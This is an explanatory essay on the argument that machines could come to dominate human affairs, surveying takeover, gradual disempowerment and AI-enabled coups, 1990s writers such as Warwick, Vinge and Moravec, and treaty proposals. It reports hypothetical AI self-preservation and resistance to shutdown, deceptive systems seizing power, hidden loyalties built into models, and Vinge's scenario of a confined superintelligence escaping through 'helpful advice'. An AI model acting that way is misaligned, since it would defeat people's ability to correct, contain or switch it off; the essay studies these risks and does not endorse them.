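# The argument that machines could come to dominate human affairs, and proposals for arms-control treaties to prevent it

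## What does it mean for machines to dominate human affairs?

Machines would dominate human affairs if they, rather than people, made the decisions that determine humanity's future, and people could not reverse this. Engineers, scientists and campaigners have warned of this danger since the 1990s, when the British engineer Kevin Warwick wrote popular books on the subject. Some of them want governments to ban such machines by treaty, much as governments have agreed to limit or give up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

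Both parts of the definition are necessary. Software already decides which loans a bank approves, but this does not count as domination because the bank could go back to loan officers next year. A machine that nobody could switch off would not count either if it ran only a car park. Domination is also distinct from extinction, since people could lose control and still survive, perhaps in comfort, though much of the literature does not separate the two.

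The worry that machines could come to dominate people is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and called for every machine to be destroyed. How seriously he meant it is unclear. Nine years later he wrote to Charles Darwin that the machine chapter of his novel *Erewhon* only showed how ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Alan Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) foresaw an "explosive development in science" once a machine could design a better machine. He guessed that this would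 happen in 1978, and wanted a single such machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

Rivalry between states was part of the argument by 1966, when Cade expected the major nations to face a choice between surrendering control to "mechanical ministers" and submitting to nations that already had (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early writings). In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but favoured building them anyway, because he thought a culture that held back would be less able to survive plagues and asteroids. Anyone who proposes a treaty therefore has to address both what rival states will do and what humanity would lose by not building the machines.

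### The machines in question

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training is the computation that creates the model. A computer repeatedly feeds in text or other data, compares the model's output with the output its makers want, and adjusts the numbers slightly. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total number used in training is a measure of the model's scale.

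As a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six FLOP per adjustable number per fragment of training text (a fragment is roughly a short word). A model with 100 billion numbers and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Inference takes about two FLOP per number per fragment, so an answer a thousand fragments long takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and thirty billion such answers would take as much computation as the training run. People who draft treaties look first at training partly because one enormous computation in a building full of chips should be easier to find than many small ones.

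Developers don't write out an AI model's behaviour line by line, so it can behave in ways they did not want. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary, and the differences matter a good deal when lawmakers try to write one into law.

By December 2026 the strongest AI systems worked as agents, taking long series of steps on their own, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Its abilities remained uneven, and no public system was better than people at everything.

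### Four routes

The route familiar from films is takeover, in which machines seize control against human wishes. A system would need aims that conflict with human ones and enough ability to win. In the usual version, takeover is abrupt. The system behaves well while it is weak, then acts once it can secure an advantage that nobody can undo.

People can drift into dependence on machines without any hostile act, by handing over decisions one at a time, each time for a decent reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen in business. A firm that keeps people in charge of investments and suppliers decides more slowly than a rival that leaves those decisions to AI, and loses customers to that rival. Firms and workers then stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so after some years few people could take the decisions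 back even if they wanted to. Butler noticed something like this in the age of steam. He wrote that if his readers thought it impossible to destroy the machines, that proved their servitude had already begun.

Economic displacement would reduce people's bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. In their view, economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. Strikes disrupt production, and a state funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep wage-earners content. If human labour were no longer needed, that reason would disappear, regardless of constitutional guarantees. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control less and less of the economy. In absolute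 disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because machines outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from wide use of AI, through the loss of paid work, to people being unable to meet basic needs.

Drift and displacement reinforce each other, and the term "gradual disempowerment" covers both. The case for them rests on reasoning about incentives, with little measurement so far. That steady 60 percent could equally be evidence against the theory, since it held through the introduction of the tractor and the computer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to harder ones, but AI may take over those too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for their shared assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while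 people lose control.

A few people who own or command the machines could also come to rule. Strictly, this is not machine domination, since people still decide, but machines make it possible and it could turn into machine domination. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove that check. A leader could replace staff with systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its systems, which each generation then passes on to the next one it designs. Or a handful of insiders could keep the best systems for weapons design, strategy and hacking to themselves.

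A system that faithfully pursues its user's goals would serve a usurper very well, so alignment does not prevent people from using AI to seize power. Failed alignment is hardly better. Forethought expects that a coup using deceptively misaligned systems might succeed for a time, until the systems seized power themselves.

### The argument and its premises

In its barest form the argument for takeover has three premises and a conclusion.

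1. Intelligence gives control. People govern the fate of gorillas, and greater strength has not helped the gorillas.
2. Machines will exceed human intelligence.
3. Their aims may not be ours.
4. So control may pass to them.

The argument concludes only that machines may come to dominate human affairs. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) examine a much stronger version in *AI Survival Stories*. As Svarc sets it out in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on their paper, AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument covers the next few thousand years. A reader can reject it and still accept the weaker one, which may be enough to justify precautions. How much precaution is justified depends on how likely machines are to dominate human affairs, which the weaker argument leaves open.

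The premise about aims usually rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of nearly any intelligence could have nearly any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* takes the thesis as one of two claims from which the whole case follows ("xrisk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). The machine does not need feelings either, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the idea that only a conscious AI could be a threat as a common misconception.

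A machine could have different aims from people without taking control, and philosophers have tried to explain how one might lead to the other. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a longer argument, adapted from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Its premises include the claims that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people, and that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that wanting power is not enough, because the machine must also have superhuman abilities and, on one reading, succeed.

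Critics reject different steps of the argument. Some deny that machines will exceed human intelligence, or at least that anyone can yet see how they would. Others accept that machines will but deny that intelligence gives control. The computer scientist Yann LeCun partly agrees with this second group, because he expects defenders to have AI as good as the attackers' and breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. A third objection, which LeCun also makes, is to the premise about machines' aims. On this view, machines are designed rather than evolved, so they will have no drive to survive or rule unless somebody gives them one. Optimists about alignment also reject this premise, but because they think engineers can give machines the right aims and check that they have done so. A few people accept the entire argument and do not object to machines dominating. *Taxonomy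 of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, calls them "Anthropociders".

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure where AI optimists and pessimists disagree. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview series, said about AI up to March 2026, and then compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair. On existential risk, 40 percent of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts and 11 percent about values. The optimists' most common causal argument, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Twelve pessimists made the most common causal argument on their side, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts,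 and software did the sorting, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. If the finding holds more widely, it is mildly encouraging, because evidence can change people's forecasts more easily than their values.

Even if these objections refuted the takeover argument completely, they would do little to weaken the argument for gradual disempowerment. Machines could come to dominate through drift or displacement without having aims of their own or being better than people at everything. They would only need to be cheaper or quicker at enough jobs.

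### What a treaty would contain

An arms-style treaty is an agreement among states to ban or cap a dangerous technology. It has four parts: a forbidden act, a measurable line between what is forbidden and what is permitted, verification (how each party checks that the others comply), and enforcement against parties that do not comply.

A national bill shows what each part looks like, and how much harder some parts become between countries. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of US legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Its threshold is lower than Bostrom's. He meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, whereas the bill would cover a system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or could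 easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that might include some systems already on sale. The bill would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is hard to test for. An inspector cannot measure either ability in a model that does not exist yet, so some proposals set the limit by training FLOP instead, which a party can count beforehand.

The bill would create a federal agency to verify compliance by monitoring advanced systems at every stage. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison if they are individuals and a "corporate death penalty" if they are firms. No agency has the right to carry out inspections in every country, and no court can imprison a state, so the bill relies on diplomacy and export controls for the rest of the world. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

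Of the four routes, a treaty against building superintelligence addresses takeover most directly, because takeover requires a machine capable of seizing control. It would do far less to prevent drift and displacement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI are enough to cause both, that aligning individual systems will not prevent them, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would. A low limit like Sanders and Casar's would prevent more displacement than a high one. A treaty that halted AI progress altogether would remove the continued progress that the gradual scenarios assume, but people would still use existing systems.

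A ban could make rule by a few people less likely or more likely, depending on its terms. Forethought is concerned with systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, so a strict enough ban would prevent anyone from having them. But a treaty that reserved advanced AI for one licensed project would create the sole leading project that Forethought considers most dangerous. Good's single machine under the United Nations has the same weakness, because somebody would have to give it orders.

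A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The software in such weapons can be quite simple, so negotiators could ban them all without slowing the training of any general-purpose model. A ban on superintelligence, in turn, would not restrict armed drones. Both technologies matter to the risk of a coup. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a parliament, but robots built to obey one commander would not, and Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. It proposes a narrower remedy than a ban, in which armed forces would buy their AI from several suppliers and no single person would direct enough of it to overthrow a government.

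## What case was made in the 1990s, and how did it fare?

In September 1995 Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, told a meeting of the British Association, which promotes science to the public, that machines might one day take over the planet. (Cybernetics is the study of communication and control in people and machines.) As Connor reported in *Machines 'could take over planet'* (1995), Warwick expected a computer to match some human thinking abilities within 50 years, and thought a takeover could begin by the end of the twenty-first century. He argued that no mathematical or scientific theory ruled out a takeover, which means that one is possible but not necessarily likely.

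Eighteen months later Warwick was less careful. His book *March of the Machines* (1997) was subtitled "Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World". The day after it went on sale, he told readers of *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article about the book, to prepare for "a life of slavery".

### Warwick's argument

Warwick wrote that people rule the other animals because they are more intelligent, since plenty of animals are stronger or faster. He did not expect a biological rival. He joked that if a superhuman appeared with a thousand times normal brain power, everyone else could drop him into the Thames one night and sleep soundly. Machine intelligence is harder to get rid of because it can spread over many computers in many places. It can also grow as people add more computers, while a human brain has to fit inside a skull. In a 1999 interview, Salon's *Professor cyborg*,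 he also cited machines' advantages in speed, memory and arithmetic, and their ability to sense ultraviolet and X-rays.

An intelligent machine can't control anything until somebody connects it to something. In *March of the Machines*, Warwick argued that businesses would do this because automation is profitable, and armed forces because they are in an arms race, in which a side that leaves decisions to people may lose to one that doesn't.

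Warwick next argues that when machines modify themselves, some changes would happen to make them resist shutdown, and those machines would tend to stay on while others went off. Selection would therefore produce a will to survive without anyone designing it, roughly as it did in animals. (Later writers derive the same tendency from a machine's goals.) *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the revised edition, reports that Warwick thought this most likely in networks that trade on the stock market and in autonomous weapons such as cruise missiles. The networks pursue goals too fast for people to check each move, and the weapons already have some regard for their own survival built in.

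The remaining option is to switch the machines off. An army that switched off its automated defences would be exposed to the enemy's. Warwick wrote that nobody could switch off the internet because it is too big and people depend on it too much.

Warwick's joke about the Thames somewhat weakens the first step of his argument. He evidently thought that numbers and muscle would beat the superhuman, who ought to win if intelligence alone gave control. Intelligence must therefore be combined with some means of acting on the world and some protection against being stopped. The later steps supply both, and the argument depends mostly on them. They would also apply, at least in part, to machines that were not very intelligent.

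### The scenarios and the robots

Warwick thought that intelligent networks without a physical presence could take over only banking, the stock exchange and trade. He worried more about a defence system that answers an attack by launching missiles or pilotless fighters without human action. If its makers let it be intelligent, it might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had a similar system. People would then be pawns, and the side with the more intelligent machine would win.

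This scenario requires little more than two automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can step in, which is far less than the rest of Warwick's argument requires. Bishop, Warwick's former colleague at Reading, has rejected Warwick's main forecast since 1997, but he takes this danger seriously in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He gives the example of two pricing programs on Amazon that, in April 2011, responded to each other until they had raised the price of a scholarly book about flies to $23,698,655.93. Neither program was intelligent. Bishop calls such behavior "Artificial Stupidity" and fears that armed robots facing each other across a border, such as the one between the two Koreas, could escalate in the same way.

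Other scenarios were more lurid, such as the human farms and human pets in Warwick's article. According to Andrew, machines in the book's worst case exploit people as people have exploited farm and draught animals, and a later chapter suggests that they might hunt people for sport or stage gladiatorial combats. Warwick's reason, in his 1995 talk, was that people are not kind to less intelligent animals and so cannot rely on kindness from more intelligent machines.

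That is a fair reason not to assume machines would be kind, but a poor reason to expect them to keep people on farms. Warwick also held that machines would surpass people in practical skills, in which case they would have little use for human labourers. He accepted that machines' emotions might be quite unlike human ones, so they might not enjoy hunting for sport as people do.

As evidence that machines capable of dominating humans were coming, Warwick pointed to his laboratory's robots, especially a group of small wheeled ones called the Seven Dwarfs. They sensed their surroundings with ultrasound, avoided obstacles, looked for a recharging station and improved with practice. Later versions signalled to one another and moved as a group, and Warwick's team used a process modelled on natural evolution to improve them over successive generations. The Guinness Book of World Records listed a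 feat in which a robot in Reading that had learned to move around its pen trained another robot, in Buffalo, New York, over the internet. Warwick told Salon that this was a fairly simple demonstration that robots learn and adapt, rather than just doing what somebody programmed them to do.

He was right about that, and the same is true of modern AI models. But learning to avoid walls is very different from resisting shutdown. The robot looked for a charger because an engineer wanted it to, so the behaviour only resembles self-preservation. When the University of Illinois Press reissued *March of the Machines* (2004), it credited Warwick with robots that "behave as they wish with regard to human beings", which goes well beyond anything Andrew or Salon described. *The latest in silicon implants* (Swain, 1998) gives a more modest picture of the technology. Warwick entered a robot in a half-marathon,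 where it was supposed to follow infrared signals from a pack on his waist. Infrared from the sun disrupted its tracking, and at the starting whistle it set off in the wrong direction and fell over a kerb.

### His call for a treaty

Century, the publisher of *March of the Machines*, told buyers that Warwick saw "an urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty" to prevent robots from treating humans as humans treat animals. The publisher of the revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998), repeated the line. The proposal seems to have attracted almost no attention. Warwick left it out of his own article about the book, and Andrew, Swain and Salon's interviewer didn't mention it either.

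The publishers mentioned no forbidden act, threshold, inspections or penalties. The phrase suggests the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from getting the bomb, but that would be a poor model for Warwick's purpose. If the danger is that a machine escapes human control, one such machine in one country is enough, so limiting the number of owners would not remove the danger. His military argument also shows why any such treaty would be hard to get. A country that gave up automated defences on its own would be exposed, so rivals would have to give them up together, and each would want proof that the others had.

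By the end of the decade he was promoting a different remedy, which was to connect people to machines. In August 1998 he had a chip implanted in his arm for nine days, and it opened doors, turned on lights and started his computer as he walked around his department. He planned to connect his nervous system to a computer next, and then to his wife's nervous system. He told Salon that human brains had to be linked to machine intelligence somehow and that it was "a race against time". *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of his next book, *QI*, summed up his position as a claim that becoming cyborgs, part human and part machine, was the only hope. Unlike a treaty, which is meant to stop the race, implants are meant to help humans keep up, and they would do so only for as long as the human part of the cyborg contributed something that the machine part could not do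 better.

### What the critics answered

The most damaging reply was about the word "intelligence". Andrew pointed out that Warwick mostly equated it with the power to dominate. On that definition, the most intelligent species dominates by definition, and the claim that machines will be more intelligent simply means that they will dominate, which is what he had to prove. On other definitions, greater intelligence need not bring dominance. If it means skill at chess, for example, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, two months after the book came out, but gained no power by doing so. Don Braben complained in *New Scientist* that Warwick had failed to pin the concept down. In *QI* Warwick called intelligence multi-dimensional and subjective and let people tailor the measure to themselves, which makes it still harder to say what it would mean for machines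 to overtake us.

This objection defeats the argument as a proof, though the conclusion could still be true. To repair the argument, one would have to name the abilities that bring control, such as winning wars, making money, persuading people and designing better machines, and consider each separately.

Andrew also thought that Warwick had made the wrong comparison. Warwick compared machines that can expand indefinitely with a human brain that cannot. But people would have machines too, so the fight would be between a breakaway faction of machines and people working with loyal ones, and Andrew found takeover "rather less likely" on those terms. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva made the same point in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, and Yann LeCun still makes a version of it. It is probably the period's best objection to the takeover argument, but it depends on the loyal machines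 really being loyal and about as capable as the rebels, and on their owners noticing the rebellion in time. Nobody in 1999 could test whether these conditions would hold, and if engineers built all the machines in much the same way, a flaw that turned one against its owners might turn the rest.

Medvedev and Aldasheva made weaker arguments as well. They wrote that programmers would give the machines human goals, and that the few machines that went wrong would resemble human maniacs, with whom societies already cope. But a maniac has roughly ordinary abilities and cannot make copies of himself. Medvedev and Aldasheva also described machines as man-made human organs that extend what people do. That description fits a hammer, but it is disputed whether it fits a machine that acts on its own for days. Even if it does, people can depend completely on an artificial organ.

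John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, objected that Warwick treated machines as if they were people. He quoted a passage in which Deep Blue, having shown Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match who was the better player, deliberately let him win the match. Durant was right, and his objection matters because the farms and the hunts depend on treating machines this way. His other claim, that people use computers and computers don't use people, was accurate in 1997 but doesn't show that this will stay true. He also wondered why Warwick kept doing the research if he believed his own thesis. Salon's interviewer had the same thought when Warwick said that people would be "crazy and stupid" to give machines power over how the world operates and then described his experiments in machine intelligence. But a warning can be sound even if the person who gives it ignores it. Braben's remark that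 specialists love to share dire predictions also fails to address the argument itself.

In December 2000 the Royal Institution invited Warwick to give its Christmas lectures for children, and the committee of Britain's largest and oldest AI society protested. Writing for the committee in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) compared people like Warwick to astrologers. Colton wrote that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have opened the doors as well as the chip did, and that Warwick's opinions were far from the majority view in AI. The point about the badge is fair. But the committee refused on principle to make long-term predictions, so on the main question it gave no reason why machines would not outstrip people.

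Nelson (1997) reported in *The rise of robo sapiens* that most scientists expected people and robots to coexist helpfully, and The Futurist (1999) found experts who thought computers would take centuries to reach human intelligence, if they ever did. But the majority had no better forecasting method than Warwick.

### Vinge's case that no law could stop it

Two years before Warwick's talk, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a tighter argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge described four ways such intelligence could arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three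 depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades.

Vinge expected the runaway that I. J. Good had foreseen, in which machines design better machines, but he thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He found it implausible that machines would subject people to some of the cruder physical abuses, but he thought extinction was possible and perhaps not the worst outcome.

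Vinge considered three ways of staying in control and rejected them all. One, proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, was to confine such machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would last about 32 seconds for the keepers, and he would have more than a century to plan while they spent an hour reading his last message. Sooner or later he would offer "helpful advice" that also set him free.

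Drexler also proposed building rules into the machine as a safeguard. Vinge answered that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would favour the dangerous versions.

Vinge's objection to legal bans is the one that matters most for a treaty. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that banning it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is hard to answer when only one country bans the work, but it is a much weaker objection to an agreement that binds all the serious competitors and lets them check on each other, since nobody else would then be free to go first. Vinge gave no separate reason why such an agreement must fail. His view also contains a tension, because a country gains nothing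 by building superhuman machines first if they would end its rule along with everyone else's. He would probably reply, as the phrase "every advance" suggests, that the earlier steps do bring an advantage and that no country can be sure which step is the last.

Vinge looked for a safer route in intelligence amplification, his term for using computers to make people more capable. He wasn't reassured, because one of his reviewers warned that it might create a sinister elite, and because evolution has given people a deadly competitiveness that a machine built from scratch might lack.

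### Moravec's robots outbid people

The roboticist Hans Moravec also expected machines to displace people, but through rising prices. His book *Robot* compared humans to the marsupials of South America, in a passage that Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents, placental mammals came down from the north. They had slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, and according to Moravec they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, raising their prices until people could no longer afford to live.

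The robots in this story don't want to harm anyone. If a field earns more under a robot factory's solar panels than under wheat, the factory outbids the farmer, and the same happens with the next field. Kulveit and colleagues call much the same outcome "absolute disempowerment". The marsupial analogy is a little too neat as biology, because dozens of opossum species still live in South America. Its more important flaw is that humans, unlike marsupials, have governments.

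Moravec knew this, and wrote that the world is not a completely free market and that governments could tax the robots and keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. He had worked out the details in *The Age of Robots* (1993). As robots replace workers in farming and manufacturing, those workers stop earning and so stop paying everybody else for services. Robots buy nothing frivolous, so money accumulates with the owners of the robot companies. The majority would not tolerate that for long, and would vote to tax the companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

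People would keep the companies obedient by building the law into their software. Simple modules would score outcomes as good or bad, and much cleverer modules would plan how to achieve the good ones. Further clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any rogue company, and anti-trust rules would break up companies that grew too large.

The scheme has weak points, several of which Moravec mentioned himself. A community that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away. Companies competing for customers would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Company divisions in space, where they rarely dealt with humans, would gradually rewrite the laws built into them. The whole scheme also depends on the vote, which he called one of the very few advantages humans would keep. If governments listen to voters partly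 because they need their work and their taxes, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the vote might lose its force just when people had nothing else to rely on. Moravec was fairly relaxed about all this. He regarded the machines as a worthy successor to humanity, and Joy understood him to mean that people would eventually die out.

### De Garis and a war among people

Hugo de Garis, who later led a group in Japan that tried to build artificial brains, expected the worst violence to come from people. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) coined the word "artilect" for an artificial intellect far beyond the human level. He worried about machines that would improve themselves by making random changes and keeping those that worked. He saw little use in building moral rules into the first version, because nobody could be sure that any sympathy for humans would survive the changes.

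Humanity would therefore have to decide whether to build artilects, and he expected people to split over it. Cosmists would see creating a higher form of life as a duty, or even something like a religion. Terrans (he first called them Terras) would think the risk to humanity intolerable. A worldwide ban would need a world state to enforce it, and he thought one was unlikely to exist in time. Generals would also say they had to keep going in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers. He did think the issue was a strong motive for creating at least a skeleton world government. He also wondered whether the Cosmists could build their machines on a distant planet, but the machines might then come to Earth.

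De Garis argued in *The Artilect War* that Terrans, who oppose building artilects (machines far more intelligent than humans), would have to attack before artilects existed, because afterwards they would lose. Cosmists, who want to build artilects, would follow the same reasoning and arm themselves. The war would come late in the twenty-first century and kill billions, an outcome he was sure of in 2008. As with Warwick's defence networks, each side is tempted to fire first because it expects the other to, but here people rather than machines would do so.

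His evidence is thin. He took the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, drew a rising line through them and extended it, but nobody can forecast much from three wars picked for their size. When he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects, the votes ranged from 60/40 to 40/60. But these people had chosen to attend his talks, and voting for one side doesn't show that they would kill people on the other.

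He also calculated how capable artilects could be. A device that stored a bit on each of a trillion trillion atoms, and switched each one in a quadrillionth of a second, would process about 10³⁹ bits per second, which he rounded up to 10⁴⁰. He put the brain at 10¹⁶ bits per second, assuming 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections that carry ten bits per second. The device would be 10²⁴ times as fast. But he acknowledged that speed is not intelligence when he noted that the best supercomputers of 2008 had nearly matched the brain's rate and were still far from intelligent. His argument still raises a serious problem for treaties, because whoever enforces a ban on machines that would be unstoppable once built has a reason to attack early, on evidence that may be poor.

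### The passage on drift

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the best short statement of gradual disempowerment from the 1990s. He killed three people and wounded many others with bombs over 17 years, and in 1995 he got two American newspapers to publish his manifesto against industrial society. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted a passage from it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where readers learned who had written it only when they turned the page. Joy then reprinted the passage from Kurzweil's book. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane and feared that he could have been a target himself, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. His essay called for relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies.

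Kaczynski considered what would happen if computer scientists built machines that could do everything better than people. As society grew more complex, people would let machines make more of the decisions because the machines' decisions gave better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep everything running would be too complicated for people to make. Turning the machines off "would amount to suicide", so the machines would be in effective control. He did not suggest that people would choose to hand over power or that the machines would seize it.

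If people kept control, Kaczynski expected a tiny elite to have it. The elite would control large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. They might exterminate the rest of humanity, let it dwindle through propaganda and low birth rates, or look after it kindly and treat its discontent as an illness. In the last case, he wrote, people might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

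The part about drift avoids most of what critics held against Warwick. It doesn't depend on loyal machines fighting rebellious ones, or on machines having human motives. But it is vague about when dependence becomes irreversible, and it gives no evidence that people would fail to notice. Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, who had built a powerful parallel supercomputer. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is an odd reassurance, because the drift Joy worried about happens through people gradually getting used to such changes.

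Andrew raised a similar worry in his review of Warwick, that people might come to depend too heavily on machines that seemed reliable and then meet an unforeseen fault. His example was the millennium bug, the expected failure of computers that stored years as two digits. Programmers repaired the important systems, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. That counts somewhat against Kaczynski, since people recognised a dangerous dependence and dealt with it, though they could do so only because enough programmers still understood the old code.

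### The predictions and the record

Many of the dates that writers predicted in the 1990s have now passed. Warwick's publisher made the boldest predictions. On the jacket of the 1997 edition, it predicted robots with the brain power of a cat within five years and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to 50 years. In another version of its description, it predicted robots perhaps as intelligent as humans in ten years. A year later, its description of the revised edition gave no dates for either level of intelligence.

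| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots with a cat's brain power (Warwick's publisher) | 1997 | 2002 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Robots more intelligent than humans (Warwick's publisher) | 1997 | 2007 to 2047 | Early date missed, late date still open |
| Computers with at least roughly human brain power (Warwick, to Salon) | 1999 | 2019 to 2029 | Met on some estimates of raw speed, disputed on ability |
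| Superhuman intelligence (Vinge) | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open, with four years left |
| General-purpose robots at the level of a reptile (Moravec) | 1993 | 2000 to 2010 | Missed |
| Robots that reason like humans (Moravec) | 1993 | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| One bit stored per atom (de Garis) | 2008 | About 2020 | Missed in any commercial device |

Robots were never close to matching a cat. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec judged the smartest commercial mobile robots "barely insectlike" and thought a typical personal computer inferior to a goldfish's brain. He estimated that a robot needed 100,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to be like a mouse, while the best desktop computers managed about 1,000. Their power was doubling every year, so they would reach about 8,000 MIPS in 2002, still short of a mouse. That year's notable domestic robot, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, navigated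 largely by bumping into things.

Moravec's predictions about hardware were much more accurate than his predictions about robots. He started from the retina, the only large part of the nervous system understood well enough to compare with a program. Matching its detection of edges and movement takes about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so matching the whole brain would take 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to 100 million, or 100 trillion instructions per second. He had put the figure at ten trillion in 1993, so it was only a rough guess. New York Press (1999) reported that he expected home computers to reach the higher figure before 2030. Graphics cards for home computers had passed 100 trillion operations per second by 2018, if one counts low-precision arithmetic.

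Moravec predicted that by 2010 robots would dust, deliver parcels and take out the rubbish, but general-purpose household robots were still rare in 2026. Abilities also arrived in nearly the reverse of the order he expected. He thought robots would first perceive and move like reptiles, then learn like mammals, and understand ordinary language only in the 2030s. Instead, computers could hold a conversation and write programs long before robots could reliably wash dishes. Moravec had observed in 1993 that reasoning is much easier for a machine than perceiving and acting, which explains the reversal, but he still based his timetable on robots.

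Vinge's forecast has held up best. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. By December 2026, AI had surpassed people in parts of mathematics, though not in everything. Vinge wrote that he could be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case hardware gains would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware kept improving after that. He also expected true technological unemployment as superhuman intelligence approached, but that had not arrived.

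This record supports the 1990s writers less than it may seem to. Their short-range forecasts mostly failed, and several of the others still stand only because their dates haven't arrived. A forecast with a 40-year window, like the one on Warwick's jacket, is easy to get right. Still, the experts who spoke of centuries now look more mistaken than he does.

Bishop's reasons for doubting that machines can overtake people also look weaker now. He argued that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, and that a person working with an AI system will therefore always be more powerful than the system alone. AI's results in mathematics make it hard to treat a lack of insight as a practical limit, though they do not show that AI is conscious. Chess provides a test of the claim about teams. Vinge suggested in 1993 that tournaments admit teams of people and computers, and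 for some years such teams beat the best programs. Then the programs improved until a human partner added little. If the same happens in war or business, Andrew's loyal machines might still defeat the rebels, but the people on their side would contribute almost nothing to the fight and would have to trust the machines to stay loyal afterwards.

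## Why would a machine seek control that nobody gave it?

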